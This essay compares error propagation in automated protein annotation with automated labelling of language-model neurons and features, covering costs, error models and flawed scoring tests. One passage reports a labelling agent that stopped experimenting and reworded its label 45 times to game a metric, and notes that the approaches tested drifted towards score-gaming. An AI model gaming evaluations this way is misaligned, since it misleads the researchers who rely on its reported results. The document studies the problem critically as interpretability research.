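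Common diseases were much harder to explain. For about $50 a person, a chip can test nearly two million places where people's DNA commonly differs. Studies using such chips have linked more than 70,000 variants to diseases and other traits. But neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a link to one may be due to another nearby. Most of the variants also lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, and it is often unclear which gene they affect. As Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand note, working out which linked variants cause a disease is much harder than finding the links. Each disease may involve dozens or hundreds of variants, most with weak effects.

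The expensive part is deciding what to measure and following up the hits. A screen can produce 300 candidate genes in a month. Someone then has to work out why each one matters, and a gene that encodes a channel needs a different experiment from one that encodes an enzyme. Nobody has found a way to reduce that work to counting DNA by machine, so its cost still depends on how long it takes a skilled person.

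AI agents that design experiments and run them with laboratory robots could reduce the time biologists spend studying each protein. But cells would still take days to grow, and mice would take months.

### What a model costs, and what its labels cost

Researchers had to pay to read genomes, which evolution had produced for free. An AI model is extremely expensive to produce, but anyone with the file can read it for nothing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts that the research institute updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold each year, or doubling every 5.2 months. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

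Spending has grown more slowly than computing, since newer chips do more work per dollar. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) estimates that trend for the largest models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total covers everything the company runs, including its service to customers, so it is a poor guide to the cost of any one model.

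The Grok 4 figure allows a rough cost estimate for a single training run. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. At that speed the run would take about 350 million chip-hours, or about $700 million at $2 an hour. Today's largest runs are probably bigger than Grok 4's.

Labelling a model's parts requires a record of its activity as well as its weights, but that record is cheap to make. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token. Running 30 million tokens through a model with 400 billion weights takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 17 chip-hours, at a cost of $33. Capturing rare behaviour would take much more text, but a thousand times as much would still cost only $33,000.

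The cost of labelling features has fallen. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published a pipeline for labelling sparse autoencoder features. The group estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 as the labeller, or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

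Most of the saving came from cheaper checking. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices, writing a million labels cost $3,400, while checking them by the older method, simulation, cost $96,000. In simulation, a model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature will fire on every token of a passage, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. EleutherAI replaced this with two easier tests. In one, the model sees five passages and picks out those that make the feature fire. In the other, it judges whether the highlighted words in a passage are the words that make the feature fire. One round of these tests for a million labels cost $2,540 at the same prices.

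The easier tests agree only moderately with simulation, the older test (a correlation of 0.61), though EleutherAI doesn't treat simulation as the truth either. The price also covers only five test passages per label, while EleutherAI used 70 in its own experiments. Checking a million labels with 70 passages each would take 14 rounds of five and cost about $36,000, ten times as much as writing them.

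All these prices date from 2024. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. If labelling followed the same trend, the $8,500 job would now cost about $20. Roodman describes this as faster than the price of DNA sequencing ever fell, which is true over longer periods but not for every single year. Sequencing a genome became 21 times cheaper in the year to October 2008, but the fall averaged only about sixfold per year over the three years from October 2007.

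Developers can spend such savings on more careful labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that labels features by testing hypotheses about them. It looks at passages that make a feature fire strongly and weakly, forms a hypothesis, and writes new text that should or shouldn't make the feature fire if the hypothesis is right. It can also turn the feature up or down while the model writes, to see what changes. Then it scores its label and revises it. They reported a cost of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, at least 68 times as much as EleutherAI's pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

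### A budget for ten million neurons

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons each, or 6.7 million neurons, so ten million is a reasonable round number for a large model. The table applies each price to ten million neurons and compares the result with the cost of a $700 million training run.

| Labelling method | Price per label | Ten million labels | Share of the training run |
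|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's pipeline with Llama 3.1 | $0.0009 | $8,700 | 0.001% |
| EleutherAI's pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.006 | $57,000 | 0.008% |
| Earlier methods, as EleutherAI priced them | $0.13 | $1.3 million | 0.2% |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, cheapest case | $0.39 | $3.9 million | 0.6% |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, dearest case | $1.70 | $17 million | 2.4% |

A large developer can afford even the most expensive option. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $17 million on computing and infrastructure in less than four hours. An academic group could pay for the options in the first two rows but probably not the last two, and the cost recurs with each new model.

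The budget depends heavily on whether neurons or features need labels. GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons, so EleutherAI's 1.5 million features amount to about 41 per neuron. At that ratio, a model with ten million neurons would have about 400 million features. Labeling them with the agent would cost between $160 million and $690 million, and the upper figure is about the cost of the training run. This is a good practical reason to hope that Cammarata and others are right that neurons are usable units.

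Experiments on single neurons are also affordable. Switching off one neuron and rerunning a model of 400 billion weights on 10,000 tokens takes 8 × 10¹⁵ operations and costs about one cent. Doing this for all ten million neurons would cost about $110,000. In biology even a dollar per gene is cheap, and researchers get that price only for the few properties that a pooled screen can measure, whereas with a model they can measure anything it does.

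So the first premise needs a qualification for models. In genomics, reading became cheap first, while experiments stayed expensive for most purposes. Reading a model and experimenting on it are both cheap from the start, at least for one part at a time.

Testing combinations of neurons costs far more than testing neurons one at a time. Ten million neurons make 5 × 10¹³ pairs, so testing every pair at a cent each would cost about $500 billion. Researchers can't ignore combinations, because changing a single neuron seldom makes a model get a fact wrong. Gradient methods avoid most of the cost, but they are least reliable where neurons interact strongly. Geneticists have the same problem on a smaller scale. The roughly 20,000 human genes make 200 million pairs, and no screen has come close to testing them all in even one type of cell.

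### Whether money or checking is the bottleneck

Spending more per label did not produce better labels in a small test by Parkhamchuk and Payne, which is some evidence that a lack of money isn't what holds labelling back. On 27 features of a small open model, their agent's labels scored 81.6% on average, while labels from the standard one-shot pipeline scored 83.8%. Experienced interpretability researchers labelled the same features, using tools for testing prompts and for turning features up and down, and their labels scored 67.6%.

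The individual labels suggest that the agent and the experts did better work than their scores indicate. One feature fired on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The expert's label mentioned all three and scored 59% on the test of picking out the right passages, while the pipeline's label mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5%. The more complete label apparently did worse because it was harder for the scoring model to apply. A simple script that tried several approaches and kept whichever label scored highest beat both the agent and the pipeline. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the score.

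This was a small study, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, produced all the automated labels and scores. A stronger scorer might handle detailed labels better. Parkhamchuk and Payne also suspect that many features have no short, accurate description, so spending more on labels or checks would not produce one. But the result fits the breakdown of EleutherAI's costs. Writing a plausible label has been cheap since 2024. Checking whether it is right costs more, and the tests cheap enough to run on every label can give high scores to wrong ones.

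A developer could easily afford simulation, a more demanding automated check. At 2024 prices, it would cost $960,000 for ten million neurons, or 0.14% of the cost of the training run. But simulation also tests only whether a label predicts when a neuron will fire, so a label that correctly described what the neuron adds to the output, such as "adds the word John", would get no credit. Money would help more if researchers agreed on a test worth running at this scale.

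People could do the checking instead, but their time has not become cheaper. If a specialist needs half an hour per neuron, ten million neurons would take five million hours, or about 2,800 working years. At $100 an hour, this would cost $500 million, on the same scale as the training run. This is interpretability's closest equivalent to the three years of a biologist's time for each protein. Interpretability researchers may escape this constraint sooner than biologists, because an AI agent can do every step of the work on a computer, without growing cells. But they would first need a way to tell whether the agent's work was correct.

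Sampling is much cheaper. A developer needs to check about 1,070 randomly chosen labels to estimate the share that are wrong to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. That would take 535 hours and cost about $53,000. The developer would then know roughly how many of the ten million labels were wrong, but not which ones.

An auditor investigating one suspicious behaviour needs correct labels on the neurons behind that behaviour, so the share of wrong labels across the whole model is of limited use. If a tracing method picks out 300 neurons, a specialist can check them all by hand for about $15,000. The result can be no better than the tracing, because nobody will check a neuron that the method missed.

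## How automated annotation spread errors through protein databases

Biologists had to choose between automated labels and careful checks long before interpretability researchers did, and they mostly chose automated labels. In 2017, about 214,000 proteins in UniProt, the most widely used protein database, had a label for the chemical reaction they speed up. Experiments supported only about 7,000 of those labels (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025, *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*). Software had inferred the rest. The second premise, that many such labels are unreliable, depends on how often the software was wrong.

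### How software copies an annotation

Annotation transfer usually takes four steps:

1. Software compares the new protein's sequence with every sequence in a database and scores how well each pair lines up.
2. It discards matches that score below a threshold.
3. It copies the annotation of the best remaining match to the new protein.
4. The new protein enters the database with its copied annotation, and the next search can use it as a source.

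The threshold is often an E-value, the number of equally good matches that a search would produce by chance:

*E* = *mn* / 2^*S*

Here *m* is the length of the new protein, *n* is the total length of all the proteins in the database, and *S* is the score. For a protein of 300 amino acids and a database of 10¹¹ amino acids, a score of 50 gives an E-value of about 0.03, and a score of 100 gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, used a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, which they considered fairly common among biologists.

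A tiny E-value means that the resemblance between two proteins is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the proteins may still do different things. During evolution, a gene often duplicates and one copy then gains a new function. Biologists call the copies paralogs. Piezo1 and Piezo2 are paralogs that still do much the same thing, but in many families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions), a few changed amino acids are enough to make a paralog act on a different molecule.

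Unrelated proteins can contain similar sequences. The parts of proteins that cross a cell membrane look alike because they have to repel water, and signal peptides, short tags that direct a protein out of the cell, look alike for similar reasons. In *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases*, Wong, Maurer-Stroh and Eisenhaber (2010) describe two searches they ran for collaborators. The first matched a yeast protein, Eco1, to a family of enzymes that attach acetyl groups to other molecules, and experiments later confirmed that Eco1 does this. The second matched a mould protein to a family of bacterial proteins that bind dissolved substances, but they had only a signal peptide in common. Both scores looked significant, so a program that relied on the score alone would have accepted both matches.

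A sound match can also produce a wrong annotation if the matched entry contains an error. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2007) describes how a program put an enzyme in the wrong class because the enzyme closely resembled a misclassified protein in Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators review by hand. The Swiss-Prot entry gave a different class from the paper it cited. Once the researchers corrected the entry, the program classified the first enzyme correctly.

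### How errors build up

Suppose that each copy introduces an error with probability *p*, that the original experiment was right, and that nobody corrects anything. An annotation that is *k* copies away from its experiment is then right with probability

(1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 5% and *k* is 10, this comes to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of the annotations at the end of such chains are wrong.

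A real database contains chains of many lengths. Gilks and colleagues published a probabilistic model of how errors spread through a growing database in 2002. Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, extended it to databases organised in levels. A stripped-down model is enough to show how such a process behaves. Let *e* be the share of new entries that come with their own experiment, and *q* the share of existing entries that are wrong. Every other new entry copies an existing one at random, so a new entry is wrong with probability

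(1 − *e*) × [*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*]

The first term in the brackets is the chance of inheriting an error, and the second is the chance of copying a correct annotation and getting it wrong. The share of wrong entries stops rising when new entries are wrong exactly as often as old ones. This happens at

*Q* = (1 − *e*)*p* / *r*, where *r* = *e* + *p* − *ep*

The UniProt figures for 2017 suggest a value of about 3.3% for *e*. With *p* at 5%, *Q* is 59%, though the database approaches that level slowly. If it starts with only correct entries and grows *g*-fold, the share of wrong entries is

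*q* = *Q* × (1 − *g*^(−*r*))

After thousandfold growth, *q* would be about 26%.

These numbers are not estimates for UniProt, because *p* differs greatly between families and real software copies from the most similar entry rather than a random one. In a well-studied family, that entry may be the tested protein itself. The model is more useful for comparing policies. If software copied only from tested proteins, no annotation would be more than one copy from an experiment, and the share of wrong entries would stay below 5% however large the database became. But many proteins have no tested relative close enough to copy from, so they would get no annotation.

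### A check of 37 enzyme families

The best-known measurement of actual errors comes from *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009). The study covered 37 enzyme families for which experiments had established both the reaction and the amino acids needed to carry it out. The families belonged to six superfamilies. The members of a superfamily are related and share some chemistry, but each family carries out a different overall reaction.

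In February 2006 the team downloaded four databases: Swiss-Prot; KEGG, which linked proteins to maps of metabolism; and GenBank NR and TrEMBL (UniProt's unreviewed part), which held mostly automated annotations. Across the four, 7,255 sequences had a label naming one of the 37 reactions.

A label counted as wrong if its sequence failed any of four tests. The sequence had to match the known patterns of the superfamily, match those of the particular family, and contain the amino acids that the reaction requires. It also had to score at least as high against the family's pattern as the lowest-scoring known member.

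In the three databases other than Swiss-Prot, the average error rate for a superfamily ranged from about 5% to 63%. Rates varied even more between families within a superfamily. In GenBank NR, 90% of the labels for one enzyme, mandelate racemase, were wrong, while a related family had no errors. For 10 of the 37 families, the error rate exceeded 80% in at least one database. Swiss-Prot was far more accurate, with average error rates at or very near zero for four of the six superfamilies, although a few of its families also had high error rates.

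Overpredictions made up 85% of the errors in GenBank NR. For example, one protein had the label "mandelate racemase" but instead matched a related family, fuconate dehydratase, and had all the amino acids needed for that family's reaction. Eleven very similar proteins had the same wrong label, probably because software had copied it.

Almost none of the relevant sequences submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 were mislabelled, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Schnoes and colleagues had expected newer entries to be more accurate, since the tools had improved. When they mapped the sequences by similarity and date, they saw single mislabelled proteins followed in later years by similar proteins with the same wrong label.

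In the simple model, a modest error rate can produce a rise like this. If a database starts out correct, adds no new experimental results and grows 300-fold, an error rate of 7.5% per copy makes 40% of the newest entries wrong. But the rise could also have happened with little copying of errors if, for example, later projects sequenced more unusual species whose proteins were harder to match. Schnoes and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations because GenBank's records don't show how each sequence got its annotation.

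When the team later rechecked 111 of the 1,112 sequences it had found to be mislabelled in GenBank NR, 107 (96%) still had the same labels. Three had been corrected, and one no longer had a functional label.

The study tested the databases on difficult cases. It covered superfamilies whose members look alike but carry out different reactions, where annotation transfer should be especially error-prone, and Schnoes and colleagues warned against applying their percentages to whole databases. Their threshold was also strict, since a genuine but unusual family member could score below every known one. When they loosened it, the error rates fell somewhat, but in most families most of the flagged sequences still failed. They also ignored words such as "putative" and "probable", so they counted cautious labels as firm claims. Even so, when other laboratories later tested 27 of the proteins, the results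 showed that the team had classified 26 correctly.

### Errors that outlived their refutation

A repeated spelling mistake can reveal copying between database entries. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 entries that described a protein as "Putaitve". Of these, 62 fell into eight families of similar proteins, as we would expect if software had copied the description from one family member to another. But six of the eight families came from a single genome project, so much of the copying may have happened within that project.

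The same researchers traced a more serious error. In May 2010, a database received a predicted fungal gene that joined two unrelated proteins: Nup75, which forms part of the pores in the cell's nucleus, and aconitase, an enzyme that helps produce energy. The RNA data contained no evidence that the aconitase part belonged there. The likely cause was a mistake in joining the short stretches of DNA sequence that cheap sequencing produces. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four Nup75 proteins from other fungi entered the databases under the name "aconitase", although they don't resemble aconitase at all.

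Human curators can also pass on errors. *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* (Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni, 2013) traces the history of an enzyme that releases urea but was labeled with a different reaction. When a Swiss-Prot curator wrote the entry for the *E. coli* version in 2000, they took other details from the experimental paper but assigned the wrong reaction, probably because a related protein already had that label. The error survived for about 20 years and 90 database releases, even though several papers described the enzyme correctly and experiments had demonstrated its activity directly.

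Corrections spread less easily than errors. GenBank is an archive, and only the people who submitted a record can change it. In *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022) explain that one submission can generate records in several other databases, and that those records can supply annotations for later submissions. Often nothing documents which record an annotation came from, so someone who corrects the original has no list of the copies. Researchers have tried to reconstruct this history from the text of the annotations. *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?* (2013), for example, traced reused sentences from one UniProt entry to another.

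### Why the estimates differ

| What the researchers checked | Share wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Matches to certain family patterns that include a membrane segment or signal peptide | At least 2.1–13.6% | Wong and colleagues |
| Annotations of a few small genomes, in two early studies | At least 8% | Schnoes and colleagues |
| Curators' Gene Ontology annotations not based on similarity | 13–18% | Jones and colleagues |
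| Curators' Gene Ontology annotations based on similarity | 49% | Jones and colleagues |
| Labels for 37 enzyme families, averaged by superfamily, outside Swiss-Prot | 5–63% | Schnoes and colleagues |
| Labels for one class of enzymes, partly tested by experiment | 78% | Pop and colleagues |

Early studies compared the annotations that different groups had given to the same genome. Where two groups disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison misses any mistake that both groups made. It therefore gives only a minimum for the error rate.

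Jones and colleagues found a way to estimate errors without knowing the right answers. They took pairs of similar proteins and measured how well their annotations agreed. Then they added errors on purpose, at known rates, and found that the agreement fell in a straight line. By extending the line backwards to the level of agreement expected in an error-free database, they could estimate how many errors were there to begin with. For annotations based on similarity, the agreement was 30.5%, it fell by 0.282 percentage points for each point of added error, and they put the error-free level at 44.2%. This gives

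(44.2 − 30.5) / 0.282 ≈ 49

The 44.2% is the weak point because it had to be estimated, as there is no error-free database to measure. Jones and colleagues estimated it in two ways and got almost the same answer, but both methods relied on assumptions they called significant simplifications. They also counted missing and overly general annotations as errors, so their 49% error rate includes more than false statements.

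Even for Swiss-Prot, the measured error rate depends on which types of annotation a study checks. Jones and colleagues cite an earlier study that covered five types and found errors in 33–43% of Swiss-Prot's annotations. Schnoes and colleagues found average error rates near zero in the 37 families, but they checked only which reaction an enzyme carries out.

The error rate of automated annotation varies by protein family. A rate below 10% is plausible for proteins with a close, tested relative and no confusing paralogs, but in families full of paralogs, most labels can be wrong. Database entries don't indicate which case applies.

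The damage to biology seems to have been smaller than these figures suggest. Pop and colleagues think that earlier warnings may look overstated in hindsight, because researchers analysed the data carefully and ran follow-up experiments before relying on it. But those experiments cost money, and the total harm is unknown because few people have tried to measure the errors systematically.

### Annotation by machine learning

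UniProt now annotates most of its proteins with rules and trained models, as Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) describe in *UniProt*. Its UniRule system sorts proteins into families and subfamilies, then applies rules that transfer experimentally verified annotations to the unstudied members. A second system finds rules automatically. One update to it produced 9,141 new rules and about 120 million predictions, roughly 13,000 per rule. A bad rule can therefore introduce thousands of errors, but a curator can correct the rule and run it again, which is easier than correcting thousands of separate copies.

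UniProt also uses ProtNLM, a language model from Google that generates a description of a protein from its amino acid sequence. It has named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt had listed as "uncharacterized". Laboratories can't have tested more than a tiny fraction of them.

Contests provide some independent evidence on such methods. In CAFA, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, teams predict the functions of a set of proteins, and the organisers score the predictions against experimental annotations that the teams haven't seen. UniProt's curators helped prepare the fifth contest, and Bateman and colleagues report a good success rate. They had less success with a contest to find where proteins bind metals, in which every entry produced many false positives.

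Scoring these predictions is difficult because databases contain very few negative results. If a team predicts a function that nobody has tested, the organisers can't tell whether the prediction is false or true but not yet confirmed.

The most detailed critique is by de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*. An earlier study had used a model called DeepECTransformer to predict EC numbers for 453 *E. coli* proteins of unknown function. EC numbers are the standard codes for enzyme reactions, with four parts that go from the general type of reaction to the exact one. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked all 453 predictions by hand against databases and published papers.

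| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already had the function | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 |
| Correct and not in UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| The same EC number repeated for many proteins | 126 |

By this count, 166 predictions (37%) were correct, but only three added anything to UniProt. For 121 proteins, the model predicted the same EC number that UniProt listed, and 87% of those numbers were already in the UniProt version used to build the model's training data.

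Some of the errors would have been obvious to a biologist. The model labelled one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of sensor, although none resembles one and experiments had already shown that eight do something else. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that the model defaults to labels that were frequent in training when a sequence contains nothing it can use.

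Other mistakes were overpredictions of the familiar kind. YegV belongs to a large family of enzymes that attach phosphate to sugars. UniProt gave its number as 2.7.1.–, leaving the last part blank because nobody knew which sugar YegV acts on. The model filled in the blank with 92, the number for a reaction that another *E. coli* protein carries out.

Even a laboratory test can support a wrong label. The original study tested three of its predictions, including one that the protein YciO does the same job as its paralog TsaC. TsaC helps to modify an RNA molecule that cells need for making proteins. In the test tube, YciO carried out the same reaction about 20,000 times more slowly than TsaC, and in living cells it does not do TsaC's job. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think the weak activity may be left over from a common ancestor. Of the four levels of explanation, the label had some support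 from the test at the level of action but failed at the level of dependence.

They also examined which amino acids most influenced the model's predictions. A few stood out when the model was right, often ones known to matter for the reaction, but almost none did when it was wrong. This difference could become a useful warning sign, but the researchers compared averages for groups of predictions, which doesn't show how well the method would flag a single wrong one.

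The study tested one model on especially difficult proteins, which remained unexplained after decades of work on one of the best-studied bacteria. A few of the 126 repeated labels are probably correct, since the researchers describe most of them, rather than all, as errors. Models do better on more familiar proteins. *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning-Assisted Enzyme Engineering* reports that a model called CLEAN was 87% accurate at predicting all four parts of the EC number for a little-studied group of enzymes, as judged by laboratory tests.

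According to *Predicting Functional Diversity Within Enzyme Families*, predicted Gene Ontology terms and EC classes give a useful broad picture of what an organism can do, but they are too coarse to identify an enzyme's exact biological function.

### Which safeguards worked

Expert review has the best record. Swiss-Prot's curators read the papers and evaluate each annotation, and the database's error rate in the 37 families was far below that of the automated databases. Part of the gap may exist because Swiss-Prot contains an unusually large share of well-studied proteins. Curators are far too slow to cover everything. They have reviewed the entries for fewer than 1% of the roughly 28 million proteins that UniProt links to specific reactions.

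Databases can avoid many errors by leaving part of a label blank. UniProt's "2.7.1.–" for YegV was less informative than the model's answer, but the part it gave was correct. Schnoes and colleagues recommended that all databases label a protein only with its superfamily when the evidence shows nothing more specific. This rule would have prevented most of the errors they found in GenBank NR, since 85% were overpredictions, but it would also have given users many more vague labels.

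Rules based on experiments, such as UniRule's, keep the chains of copying short. Under the simple error model, this should help a great deal, but only if each rule separates the paralogs correctly. Schnoes and colleagues found no link between how similar a family's sequences were and how often its labels were wrong, and recommended setting a separate threshold for each family instead of one for the whole database.

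Records of evidence make errors easier to trace. UniProt now shows whether each piece of information came from a publication, a transfer rule or an algorithm, according to *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration*. Users can therefore keep only the experimental annotations. Pop and colleagues doubt that the people who build training sets for new models routinely do so. If they don't, a model can learn from another program's predictions, and its own can then end up in the next training set.

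Relying on people to report errors afterwards has worked least well. UniProt invites researchers to send in papers and corrections, and a curator checks each submission. By mid-2024, these submissions had improved the entries for 3,504 out of about 246 million proteins.

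## Errors in automated labels for the parts of models

Biologists had been using software to annotate proteins for decades before anyone used software to label every neuron in a language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. They scored the labels by simulation, in which a model uses a label to predict the neuron's activations, and the predictions are compared with the real ones.

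Just over 1,000 labels, or about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI said at the time that the "vast majority" scored poorly and that people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. It also noted that even a high-scoring label can leave out what a neuron does. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "full stops" would predict well when the neuron fires, but it wouldn't show which of these the neuron does.

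Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to the highest-confidence labels. The first checked whether a neuron fired on all the text its label described and on no other text. The second checked whether changing the neuron's activity changed how the model handled the concept. The labels had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the second.

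### How the standard pipeline works

Most researchers now label sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the EleutherAI pipeline that many of them use:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each feature fires.
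2. Choose passages in which the feature fires, and highlight the tokens that set it off. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
3. Have the labeller describe what these passages have in common.
4. Have a language model, the scorer, use the description to predict where the feature fires in other passages.

The two usual tests in step 4 are EleutherAI's cheaper substitutes for simulation, called detection and fuzzing. Suppose the label is "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In detection, the scorer should accept a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, where the scorer judges highlighted words, it should reject a sentence about football coaches if the highlighted word is "about". A common way to combine the verdicts is balanced accuracy:

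score = ½ × (share of correct passages accepted + share of incorrect passages rejected)

Guessing scores 50% on average.

The choice of passages in step 2 has a large effect on the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be too narrow, while labels based on the whole range can be too vague to mean much. In an extreme case, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* tested labels for 40 features of the open model Gemma 3 27B. Each label was based on the feature's top five passages and tested on the next ten, and the scores were close to chance. One feature's label mentioned Redbubble because its top three passages were about selling designs on that website. The fourth passage seemed to come from a honey seller's website, the seventh was a note about software fixes, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. The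 sample was small, and the author later called this way of splitting the passages inadequate.

Some features never reach step 3. In one large autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues studied, about 15% of the features in a typical layer didn't fire once in the 10 million tokens. The share dropped to 1% when they used text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

### Nineteen failures in fifty labels

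Parkhamchuk and Payne checked this pipeline's labels by hand for the first 50 features of one autoencoder trained on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They judged that 19 of the labels (38%) failed.

| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow or too broad | 7 | A label listed individual tokens and missed that the feature also responds to paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input, though the feature is about the output | 7 | A label described the preceding text, though the feature anticipates a word to do with applications |
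| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | A label used 89 words where 14 would do |

The 50 features weren't a random sample. If they had been, the true failure rate for this autoencoder would probably lie between 26% and 52%. Other layers or models might give a different result. If the three labels that were merely hard to read weren't counted as failures, the rate in the sample would be 32%. Only two of the 50 labels were plainly false.

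Schnoes and colleagues found that most wrong labels in GenBank NR were overpredictions. Here, at most seven of the 19 failures were overpredictions, because that group of seven also includes labels that were too broad. Another seven labels described what triggers the feature when the useful description was of what the feature does.

Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature, which makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. For other features, one description isn't enough. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature that activates on words about cats and makes the model more likely to produce words like "cute" and "lovely". The label "cats" correctly describes what the feature responds to, but someone using that label to predict the effect of turning the feature up would probably expect more words about cats.

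Sometimes a label is poor because the feature has no clear pattern to describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability experts to sort all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from the same family. Each expert gave a final verdict on about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. By this method, 45–51% of the features had good labels. Another 43–46% fired on passages with no apparent pattern, so a better labeller can't do much to improve their labels.

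Other features had boundaries that made no sense. One fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Someone checking either label separately would find no error.

The percentages for the whole autoencoder are rough, because the classifier was much less accurate than the experts. The comparison with automated scores is more informative. Kim and colleagues built a reference set of 233 features, which one of them labelled with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. Sorting by automated scores alone identified only 10% of the patternless features in this set and misclassified 58% of them as having good explanations. The experts identified 67–87% of them in their sessions.

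### What the scores reward

In Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison on 27 features, human experts investigated the features most thoroughly but scored lowest, at 67.6%, against 83.8% for the standard pipeline and 81.6% for the experimenting agent. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the top ones, which look clean, and the experts tried to write labels that covered the weaker ones too.

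Nearly all of the experts' deficit came from detection and fuzzing, the two tests in which a language model has to apply the label. The experts' labels scored 58% on detection, against 85% for the pipeline's, and did about as badly on fuzzing. On a third test, which only measures how similar a label and a passage are in meaning, the experts' labels scored 86% and the pipeline's 88%. For the feature that predicts words to do with applications, the expert's label, which described the mechanism, scored 55% on detection, while the pipeline's label, which described the preceding text, scored 85.5%.

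Short labels that are easy to apply tended to score better, and the agent adapted to this. On one feature, it stopped experimenting and reworded its label 45 times in a row to gain two percentage points. The comparison covered only a few features, all from one layer of one model, so it can't establish how widespread the problem is.

A program can even pass some of these tests without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The code that built the tests for GPT-2 features highlighted an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature didn't fire and 1.9 where it did. Chen's rule, which only counts the highlighted tokens, scored 96.9% when given the number used in the non-firing passages, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. A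 version that wasn't given that number scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

The language models don't seem to have used the count, and removing the clue made no difference to the one scorer Chen retested, so Chen didn't show that published rankings are wrong. But if a rule that ignores the label can get 97% on such a test, a score of 84% is weak evidence that the label is accurate. Labels do contain real information. In Chen's test on ordinary passages without such clues, a scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the features' activity when it was given the real labels, and 0.01 when it was given shuffled ones.

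Scores for individual features also change a great deal when researchers repeat the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this with

reliability = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

where *B* is how much scores vary between features, and *W* is how much one feature's score varies between repeats. A value of 1 means that repeating the test changes nothing, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the result for a small model, Pythia-160M, followed by a larger one, Apertus-8B.

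| What changed between repeats | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random sample of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| The labeller | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
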